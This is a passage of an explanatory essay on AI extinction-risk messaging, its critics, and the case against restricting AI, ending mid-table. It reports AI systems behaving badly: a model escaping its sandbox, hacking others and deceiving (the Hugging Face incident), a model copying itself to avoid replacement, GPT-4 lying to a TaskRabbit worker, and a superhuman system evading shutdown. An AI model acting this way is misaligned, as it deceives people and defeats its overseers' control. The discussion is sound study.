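In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, extinction tied for the top reason not to build superhuman AI. The survey's format may explain why this seems to contradict the message tests. Respondents rated each reason separately, and each won majority support, whereas the Seismic test forced people to choose.

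The subject also differed, and extinction is a more obvious objection to superhuman AI than to AI in general. The institute's list of reasons did not include children or unemployment, but a separate list about expert-level AI did include unemployment. Bryson Gillette found that 61% called it a good reason to hold back, compared with 64% for AI systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways. So when people do not have to choose between the two, they are no more likely to call job loss a good reason than loss of control.

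Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without giving them a list. Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. A campaign that relies on fear of extinction from AI may have to create that fear first, while one about harm to children can draw on worries parents already have.

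### Have the events of 2026 changed the ranking?

AI has probably become more salient since the Seismic survey. GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. The question and most of the countries differed from Seismic's, so the two surveys cannot show how much salience rose. They also do not show whether people were thinking about jobs or extinction.

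The best evidence that catastrophe has become a more persuasive subject comes from focus groups in July and August 2026. The research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. It tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends telling the story in this order:

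1. **Present harms:** jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. **An emerging problem:** the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and behaved deceptively.
3. **Future harms:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
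4. **Remedies:** specific rules, such as government testing, mandatory reports of incidents and a "kill switch".

In July, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these citations with an account of the incident, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and the warnings of future harms no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

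The August participants also brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other science fiction. The script may have encouraged this, because it included an admission that the risk sounded like something from Hollywood. They still took the warning seriously in this setting, probably because they had just heard about a real event that resembled science fiction.

These results are suggestive at best. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or name a client. It changed other parts of the script between July and August, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. The researchers already expected that starting with present harms would work. They didn't compare the recommended order with any other, and no group heard the extinction warning first.

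The Hugging Face result fits the idea that people need an example before a danger seems real. That may be why warnings about extinction did badly in 2025, when campaigners had mostly forecasts and thought experiments. The incident made the future harms in the July script more believable, but the result doesn't show that people would now choose them over jobs or children. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, people were still more concerned about humans misusing AI than about AI agents doing harm on their own. The ranking from 2025 and early 2026 may be out of date, but it is the best available until someone repeats a forced-choice test.

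### Which harm should campaigners lead with?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* advises campaigners to start with everyday harms even if their goal is to prevent a catastrophe. Anger about one harm can produce rules that also reduce larger risks. For example, lawmakers responding to suicides linked to chatbots might require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with far more dangerous systems. The paper acknowledges that lawmakers might instead only restrict the product, for example by setting age limits for chatbots.

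Some people who fear extinction object that this strategy hides their real concern. One commenter on *AI safety policy won't go on like this*, a post that welcomed a move away from talk of AI killing everyone, replied that extinction might be an unsexy subject but "it's still the thing I care about". The strategy could also backfire. Parents who join a campaign about chatbots may feel used if they later learn that its organizers mainly want to stop superhuman AI, and opponents will be eager to tell them.

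A campaign can also lose control of its supporters. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued that a movement recruited through anger about jobs, inequality or technology companies would end up pursuing those causes, because they offer simpler demands than AI safety, where the most useful policies keep changing. Politicians might also discount public support for regulation if they learned that a few funders had organized it. Leicht preferred separate groups that each openly represent a narrow interest, such as artists concerned about copyright, but did not conclude that campaigners should lead with extinction.

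Other campaigners hope to find a concern that both sides share. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a coalition against the concentration of power and wealth. The Clearer Thinking results give this some support, since authoritarian control ranked third and concentration of power fifth. But inequality did poorly in the Seismic test, so a message about power may work better than one about wealth.

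The order that Engagious recommends avoids much of the honesty problem, because listeners hear about extinction before the request to support regulation. They may not need to believe the extinction warning to support regulation. In July, participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

Those policies included testing and incident reports, but not a pause. A government can respond to job losses with retraining and to harmful chatbots with age limits, while letting AI development continue. Campaigners who want a pause or a ban have to persuade people that more capable AI is itself the danger, even though that is the least popular warning.

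## Are warnings of extinction a distraction, a sales pitch or science fiction?

Some critics would object to warnings of extinction even if the warnings moved people to act. They argue that the warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, that AI companies use them to sell products and shape the law, or that the danger is science fiction.

A warning of extinction can distract people, or enrich whoever gives it, and still be correct. Of the three criticisms, only the charge of science fiction denies the danger. The critics also disagree about regulation. Many who complain of distraction want strict rules for AI products already on the market. David Sacks, who as White House "AI czar" accused the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear for its own benefit, thought American states were regulating too much.

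### Distraction from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk lowers concern about harm AI does now or soon, such as bias, job loss and deepfakes. Its best-known statement is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought doomsday talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

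Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care.

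The distraction argument is strongest when it is about scarce time and money. A legislative committee that spends its year on superhuman AI has less time for software that wrongly denies people housing. The people this software hurts are often poor and have few ways to get a committee's attention.

The complaint predates ChatGPT. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. Most of the stories these scholars heard about AI presented it as either a menace or a miracle cure, and they thought both kinds misled the public. The interviews did not test whether the scholars were right about the public.

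The usual reply is that people can care about both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan made this case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), two months after the *Nature* editorial. In Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), even a blogger outside the "doomster" camp faulted the editors for dismissing the danger "without engagement". But this reply does not show that people do care about both, and for almost two years neither side had experimental evidence.

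#### What the experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

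Participants then rated the harms. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Study 1: February 2024, 3,000 Americans | Study 2: May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: June 2024, 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
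| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines had the effect their content would suggest. An increase of 0.28 equals about one person in four moving up a step on the five-point scale. Five of the six figures in the other three rows are also increases, whereas they should be decreases if worry about extinction crowded out other worries.

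The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because a biased hiring program seems minor compared with human extinction. This is the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis, but it is weak. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they applied a stricter standard for statistical significance, which the drop narrowly missed. The drop also did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants and which they designed partly to check the earlier results.

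Of the increases, only the two for existential harm and the 0.18 for immediate harm in Study 1 meet the same standard. That 0.18 is hard to interpret, because the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm. Hoes and Gilardi realized that people might be answering about either likelihood or severity, and asked about the two separately from Study 2 onward. The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care much less about bias or job loss, but weak evidence that they make people care more.

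Participants could also rate every harm as serious. In Study 3 they gave existential risks, immediate risks and the benefits of AI about the same score for impact, which suggests that many people gave high scores to anything that sounded important. A ranking would test distraction better. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings but do not report the results in the main text of their article.

It also does not report what happened to support for restrictions. The researchers asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, and Study 2 added questions about AI policies. Those answers would show more directly than any rating whether warnings of extinction weaken support for restrictions. In the May 2024 experiment, the negative article, which was not specifically about extinction, slightly raised support for federal regulation, the opposite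 of what the *Nature* editors would predict.

Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work. That is good advice, but the experiments support it only for the public.

#### Lawmakers, funders and editors

People can easily worry about extinction and other AI risks at once, but legislatures have limited time, foundations have limited money and newspapers have limited front-page space. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between individuals and institutions in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on how people humanize AI. They think the evidence weighs against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals, but leaves open how the warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

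Extinction talk could also narrow the choices that officials consider. The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that superintelligence begins as a speculative possibility and then becomes an assumption that constrains every other policy choice. Officials who take its arrival for granted will ask how to prepare for it, and may never ask whether anyone should build it. This criticism doesn't fit campaigners for a ban, who do ask whether anyone should build it.

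*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found few signs that extinction warnings had distracted American policymakers from other harms of AI. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the 2023 extinction statement and dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The paper also cites an analysis that found steady or growing search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for groups that work on it. For instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million in August 2023, more than in any earlier grant.

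These examples don't rule out a distraction effect, because interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT. Work on bias could have grown too, but by less than it would have without the warnings of extinction. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is one clear counterexample, since most of its sessions on risk were about catastrophic dangers. The paper argues that international meetings naturally take up global problems, much as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution.

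The paper accepts that some tradeoffs are real. Removing prejudice from training data is a high priority for someone worried about discrimination, but it might do nothing to control a superhuman system. A regulator with money for only one team would have to choose between the two problems.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, has publicly given up the argument that warnings of extinction are a distraction, both in policy and in individual opinion. He reasoned that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about bias had repeatedly benefited from each other's campaigns since Biden's executive order on AI, though they seldom wanted to work together.

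It is harder to judge whether extinction warnings distract newsrooms from other harms. Up to late 2024, articles about extinction were probably too few to crowd out coverage of those harms, but nobody has yet counted what the extinction stories of September 2026 replaced.

### A sales pitch

One version of this charge is that warning of a product's dangers makes it sound powerful. Bender told *National Geographic* that when companies say AI, they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab. Investors might well take a warning that a product could overthrow humanity as a sign that it is capable enough to do office work.

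Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives an example of how a frightening story can help a company. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 could not solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a person to do it through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

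The transcripts are less dramatic because they show that researchers had instructed GPT-4 to hire someone, supplied an account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. OpenAI's system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, left out those instructions.

The essay speculates that the company had found "the best advertising money can't buy", but the omission may have been careless. GPT-4 also came up with the excuse about poor eyesight on its own, so the story was misleading but not invented.

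The other version is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Suppose a law required $10 million of safety tests for every new model. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford this, but a start-up might have to close, so the large company could profit from making lawmakers afraid.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. About a year later, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

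Sacks and the *Nature* editors both thought frightening talk helps AI companies, but the editors thought it weakened the case for regulation, while Sacks thought it was producing too much regulation. They could both be right only if fear leads to rules that burden small companies and leave the large ones mostly alone. That is possible, but anyone who makes the charge should be able to name such a rule and show which companies it burdens.

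#### Do the companies gain?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found no evidence that talk of extinction attracts investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion as the warnings spread. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the funding and the warnings, by showing investors a product worth paying for and making researchers worry about how fast AI was improving.

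The paper adds that companies with dangerous products have usually played down the danger, as tobacco and energy companies did. AI companies show signs of this too. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. If the allegation is true, the company was not simply trying to make its technology sound as dangerous as possible. But a company could still welcome vague warnings about the distant future while not wanting specific complaints about its current products.

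Many people who give the warnings have no AI to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 mainly to be free to criticize the industry. More than 100 AI professors signed the extinction statement that year, according to Brauner and Chan. Such people can have other interests. A professor may want research grants, and Soares and Yudkowsky have a book to promote. But their book calls for a halt to superhuman AI, so it is unlikely to be meant to help OpenAI.

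Company leaders who signed the statement are in a weaker position. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to national governments. They did not, but an executive could answer that the danger may lie in systems several generations away, or that a company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful rivals. Both answers are coherent, but also very convenient for someone who wants to keep building.

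The sacrifice a person makes by giving a warning is therefore better evidence of sincerity than how alarming the warning sounds. The signatories of the 2023 statement gave up almost nothing because it proposed no restriction. AI companies also gave up little when they made promises to Biden that summer, because the promises were voluntary, and Hanna and Bender called them "toothless". A company that supports a binding limit on its own models gives up much more.

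Anthropic's warnings did hurt its relations with the White House. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, described the attack as the latest sign of a frustration that had been building for months. Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and stressed how much the company and the administration agreed on, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The dispute counts against the idea that the warnings were a sales pitch, but it doesn't rule out self-interest. A company might accept a quarrel with one administration in return for a reputation for safety, or for state laws that burden it less than its rivals.

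### Science fiction

The Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged people to recognize when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". Critics who call extinction warnings science fiction usually mean that the danger depends on a machine nobody has built, that the arguments for taking it seriously come from thought experiments, and that a small group of enthusiasts spread those arguments.

The story about the enthusiasts is partly true. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes the online community around Yudkowsky, where some members reportedly had nightmares about a future AI that would torture people who had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky also wrote a 122-chapter *Harry Potter* story to promote rational thinking. The article rightly warns against dismissing him on these grounds. An idea's first supporters may be eccentric and still correct.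 The worry has also spread well beyond them. Stuart Russell, who shares it, wrote a leading AI textbook and gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021.

The academic literature has a related weakness. Human-IST (2026), a research institute at the University of Fribourg, summarized a review of writing about out-of-control AI. A significant portion of the authors relied on alarmist stories that treat AI as humanlike, and some credited computer systems with consciousness. Those authors are open to the charge of writing science fiction, but the argument from instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to prevent shutdown, does not require a conscious machine.

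#### Would a machine resist being switched off?

In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it. He took this to mean that it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, in which researchers instructed the model to pursue its goal "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They had also let it find an email explaining how it could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that the remarks came from an Anthropic system card. When asked whether Anthropic's model had a survival instinct, he answered with the argument from instrumental convergence.

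Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects that argument. Mitchell replied that people are intelligent, but someone you ask to fetch coffee does not start gathering the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them.

Mitchell's example shows that intelligence does not have to produce limitless ambition. But people keep an errand in proportion because they also care about their friends, their reputation and the rest of their day. The researchers who worry about extinction doubt that developers can reliably give an AI system a similar sense of proportion. Even someone fetching coffee shows some self-preservation by looking before crossing the road.

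The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objects that only something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps maintaining itself, can care about its own survival. Current AI systems are not like that, because nothing a chatbot writes affects whether it continues to exist. For a machine to care about survival, Di Paolo argues, survival would have to be its central concern, not a subgoal it works out while doing a task for someone else.

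The danger depends on behavior, even if Di Paolo is right about caring. A chess program defends its king without caring about it, because losing the king means losing the game. Mitchell accepts a version of this point, and told Quanta Magazine that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

The essay is most useful as a warning about evidence. If a model copies itself after researchers tell it that nothing else matters, this shows that it can follow a dangerous instruction, not that it has a will to live. People should also ask what someone had told the system to do in the Hugging Face incident and any other alarming story. Finding such an instruction does not always make the story harmless, because some people will give AI systems reckless instructions outside the laboratory too.

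#### Could people just stop it?

Other skeptics accept that superhuman AI might be dangerous but expect people to stop it in time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls this the checkpoints argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to an imagined doomsday computer was "don't build one". Other writers point out that a superhuman system would at first depend on people for electricity and computer chips. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, suggested that if an AI tried to kill people, they would notice and turn the computers off. He has since warned that AI could be an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

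The paper argues that these checkpoints would be much less reliable once a superhuman system exists. By definition, the system would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets, pay people to supply what it needed, and avoid alarming anyone until it was too late to switch it off. This reply assumes that superior intelligence can overcome almost any practical obstacle, which many skeptics doubt.

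People decide whether to build such a system earlier, while they are still fully in control. Pinker offered "don't build one" as a reason not to worry, but it only works if people refrain from building one. The paper notes that the 2023 letter calling for a pause can be seen as applying the same idea. Anyone reassured by the checkpoints argument therefore has a reason to want governments to be able to stop a dangerous project.

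The paper also considers the view that human failings, such as recklessness and greed, are the real danger, so society should work on those and needn't study machine takeovers. Better regulation and more careful engineering would help with many risks. But to know which failings matter most, someone has to study how a catastrophe could happen. And if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings is too vague to act on.

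#### How likely does a disaster have to be?

Calling a danger speculative does not show that it is safe to ignore. In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could damage the seals in its rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

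Price suggests using the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI to the whole species. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. The median machine learning researcher in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, which is 500,000 times higher. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 500 times Price's limit.

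Price therefore thinks the burden of proof should be unequal, as it is in a criminal trial. Those who want to set the danger aside must be almost certain they are right, while those who want it examined need only a reasonable case. Price criticized the *Nature* editors for writing of "fearmongering narratives" and a magician's "sleight of hand" without the expertise to rule the danger out.

Price's principle seems to let anyone stop anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imagined unarmed mugger who promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on experts to filter out absurd claims, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

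The reply works only if those probabilities mean something. People can estimate the risk of flying by counting accidents, but nobody can count extinctions, and a researcher's 5% may mean little more than "unlikely but not impossible". Price answers that rough judgments are often all that risk managers have, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to study the danger, and perhaps to test for it, but a weaker reason for a pause. Slowing AI could also lead to deaths, for example by delaying medical treatments, and the same reasoning would require people to take that possibility seriously.

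Critics also point out that most AI researchers worry more about other things. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

The other 97% may still consider extinction possible. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could easily worry more about disinformation, which is already here. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that many respondents named misuse, but few explained what kind. Some may have meant faked videos and others engineered diseases.

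### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

Members of the public who reject warnings of extinction seldom give the same reasons as professional critics. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and asked whether they agreed and why. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, allowing more than one category per explanation.

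| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

Only about ten people mentioned science fiction. Campaigners who avoid talking about extinction because they expect listeners to joke about films may be worrying too much, though this evidence covers only what people write in a survey. The researchers' list of reasons does not include the idea that companies exaggerate the danger to sell AI.

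The most common answer resembles the distraction argument, but Hanna and Bender want attention for other harms from AI, while many of these respondents were thinking of nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The statement encouraged that answer by comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43% gave this answer, compared with 28% of older ones, and the researchers suspect that climate change is part of the reason.

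Some of the other answers rest on doubtful beliefs about the technology, such as the idea that an AI can do only what someone programmed it to do. Correcting those beliefs might not change many minds, because people often form an opinion first and come up with a reason when a researcher asks for one.

People who answered that AI was not a threat yet usually treated that as settling the matter. It would if we could count on noticing the danger in time and acting quickly. Someone who gives this answer, or who ranks AI below nuclear war, has little reason to oppose a cheap safety test but a fairly good reason to oppose a long and costly pause.

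## What is the case for leaving AI development unrestricted?

People can take warnings of extinction seriously and still oppose restrictions on AI development. They argue that delay would mean more deaths and slower economic growth, that China would take the lead, that rules would protect the largest companies, and that nobody can contain software. These arguments are stronger against a pause by a single country than against a limit that rival countries adopt together and can verify. They also leave unresolved how people would recover from an irreversible mistake.

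In the 2026 polls, at most 8% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly. Roughly another quarter thought the pace was about right and may see no reason for new limits, so more than 8% could support leaving development unrestricted.

### Three versions of the position

"Unrestricted" can mean no rules at all, no limits on development but ordinary laws against misuse, or no new rules until someone shows harm.

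Hardly anyone defends having no rules at all. The investor Marc Andreessen came closest in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which endorsed accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. He also described *Terminator* as an updated version of the myth of Prometheus, whom the gods punished for giving people fire. But he counted monopolies and cartels among his enemies and saw no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, so even the manifesto leaves some role for the state.

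Four months earlier, a16z, the venture capital firm Andreessen co-founded, had published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which relies on existing law to deal with misuse. He accepted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but pointed out that most of what they would do with it is already a crime. On this view, police should arrest a fraudster who clones a grandmother's voice, and the company that built the software should keep improving it.

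Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, wants lawmakers to wait for evidence of harm before regulating AI. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) proposed to a congressional working group a "learning period", which is a pause on making rules about AI.

Other think tanks oppose a ban without opposing every rule. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston (2026) argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there were better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" but said advanced AI raised real questions that policymakers should take seriously.

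### Who has to prove what?

Thierer's proposal applies permissionless innovation, the principle that people may develop a new technology unless its opponents show that it does serious harm. The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developers. Suppose a company wants to train a system far more capable than any today. Permissionless innovation would require a regulator who wants to stop the company to show that the system is dangerous, while the precautionary principle would require the company to show that it is safe. Neither side can prove much about a system that does not exist yet, so the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

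Andreessen thinks the precautionary principle would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire, and that its use against nuclear power was perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He also claims the principle was invented to stop nuclear power. This is doubtful, since historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s.

Nuclear power is a good example for the case against restricting AI. Countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting accidents. If frightening coverage of Three Mile Island helped to stop reactors, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented.

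In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), the science writer Ronald Bailey argued from past prophecies that failed, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell's warning in the 1960s that humanity "may well become extinct before the end of the century". Such failures are a reason to distrust confident predictions of doom. But nobody would be alive to record an extinction warning that came true, so a record of such warnings can contain only failures. Some warnings also fail because people act on them, and Russell spent years campaigning against the nuclear weapons he feared. Andreessen accepts in his a16z essay that a moral panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, though he thinks the panic makes the concern harder to deal with.

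The main reply to permissionless innovation is that it depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. Early cars killed people, and engineers and lawmakers responded with better brakes, seat belts and driving tests. This worked because most people survived and could learn from the crashes. Extinction would leave no one to make such corrections, so lawmakers could only prevent it by acting before there was proof of harm.

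Thierer's principle makes an exception for serious harm, so much depends on what counts as evidence of that harm. If only actual damage counts, the exception is useless against a disaster that can happen only once. If a laboratory test also counts, such as one in which a system evades its operators, the exception could justify stopping that system before its release. Supporters of permissionless innovation could then accept required safety testing, though they would probably want the government to pay for the tests and be responsible for interpreting the results.

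Supporters of fast development answer that a halt may be hard to undo as well. An agency with the power to stop AI has a reason to keep finding AI too dangerous. If AI comes to do most research and work, stopping it would stop most economic growth, so a halt would be a much larger exception than a ban on one pesticide.

Some campaigners for a halt partly share this view. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI concede that bans are usually not the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superhuman AI.

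### Lives and economic growth

Andreessen wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and called deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, made a calmer version of the argument in September 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superhuman AI. Castro expected more capable systems to speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

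Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that it must now come from technology because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He also cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its economic value. If AI followed this pattern, a delay that destroyed $100 of value would cost AI companies about $2 and everyone else about $98. The estimate is an average over past technologies and may not hold for AI, but it is a reasonable argument against the claim that a pause would hurt only billionaires.

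In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Sanders had earlier proposed that the government take half of the leading AI companies and use AI's profits for public purposes. Thierer and Thielman argue that the more the government restricts these companies, the less money there will be to share. But the $10.3 trillion is projected spending, so it is a poor measure of what patients or consumers would lose.

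Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) accused Andreessen of ignoring or belittling evidence that technologies do harm. It also asked why his promise of an AI tutor for every child should come before clean water and food for the millions who lack them. That second point is a reasonable complaint about the priorities in Andreessen's manifesto, but delaying AI would not provide clean water.

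How much people would lose by restricting AI depends on the restriction. A required safety test might delay a new system by a few weeks, while the halt in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted could last for decades. People could keep using today's AI under that agreement, so they would lose only what stronger systems would have added. But someone with a disease that is incurable today might die before the halt ended, and Scher and colleagues list the lost benefits among the agreement's disadvantages.

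If people who delay AI are guilty of murder because it would have prevented deaths, then so are people who rush it when more care would have prevented deaths.

### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superhuman AI until it has strong public support and there is scientific consensus that it is safe. James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, replied that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to build superhuman AI, with investments of more than $53 billion. In testimony at the hearing "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership", Thierer (2025) likewise told Congress that too much regulation would undercut American efforts to stay ahead.

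Many campaigners for a ban agree that America should not stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superhuman AI, accepts in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that restricting AI development only in the United States would weaken the country economically and militarily.

The disagreement is about whether both countries could stop together. Skeptics argue that each government would cheat, because it would be better off building AI whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) checks this claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

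In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the contest, losing is worth 0. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states by an amount *C*. If *C* is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and fairly certain that superhuman AI is possible. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it has about an 82% chance of winning in the model, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. A state whose rival is racing needs a much stronger reason to pause, because pausing would reduce its own chance of winning to about 18%. By the same formulas, the threshold for *C* is then about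 8.9.

| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with a safe win | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
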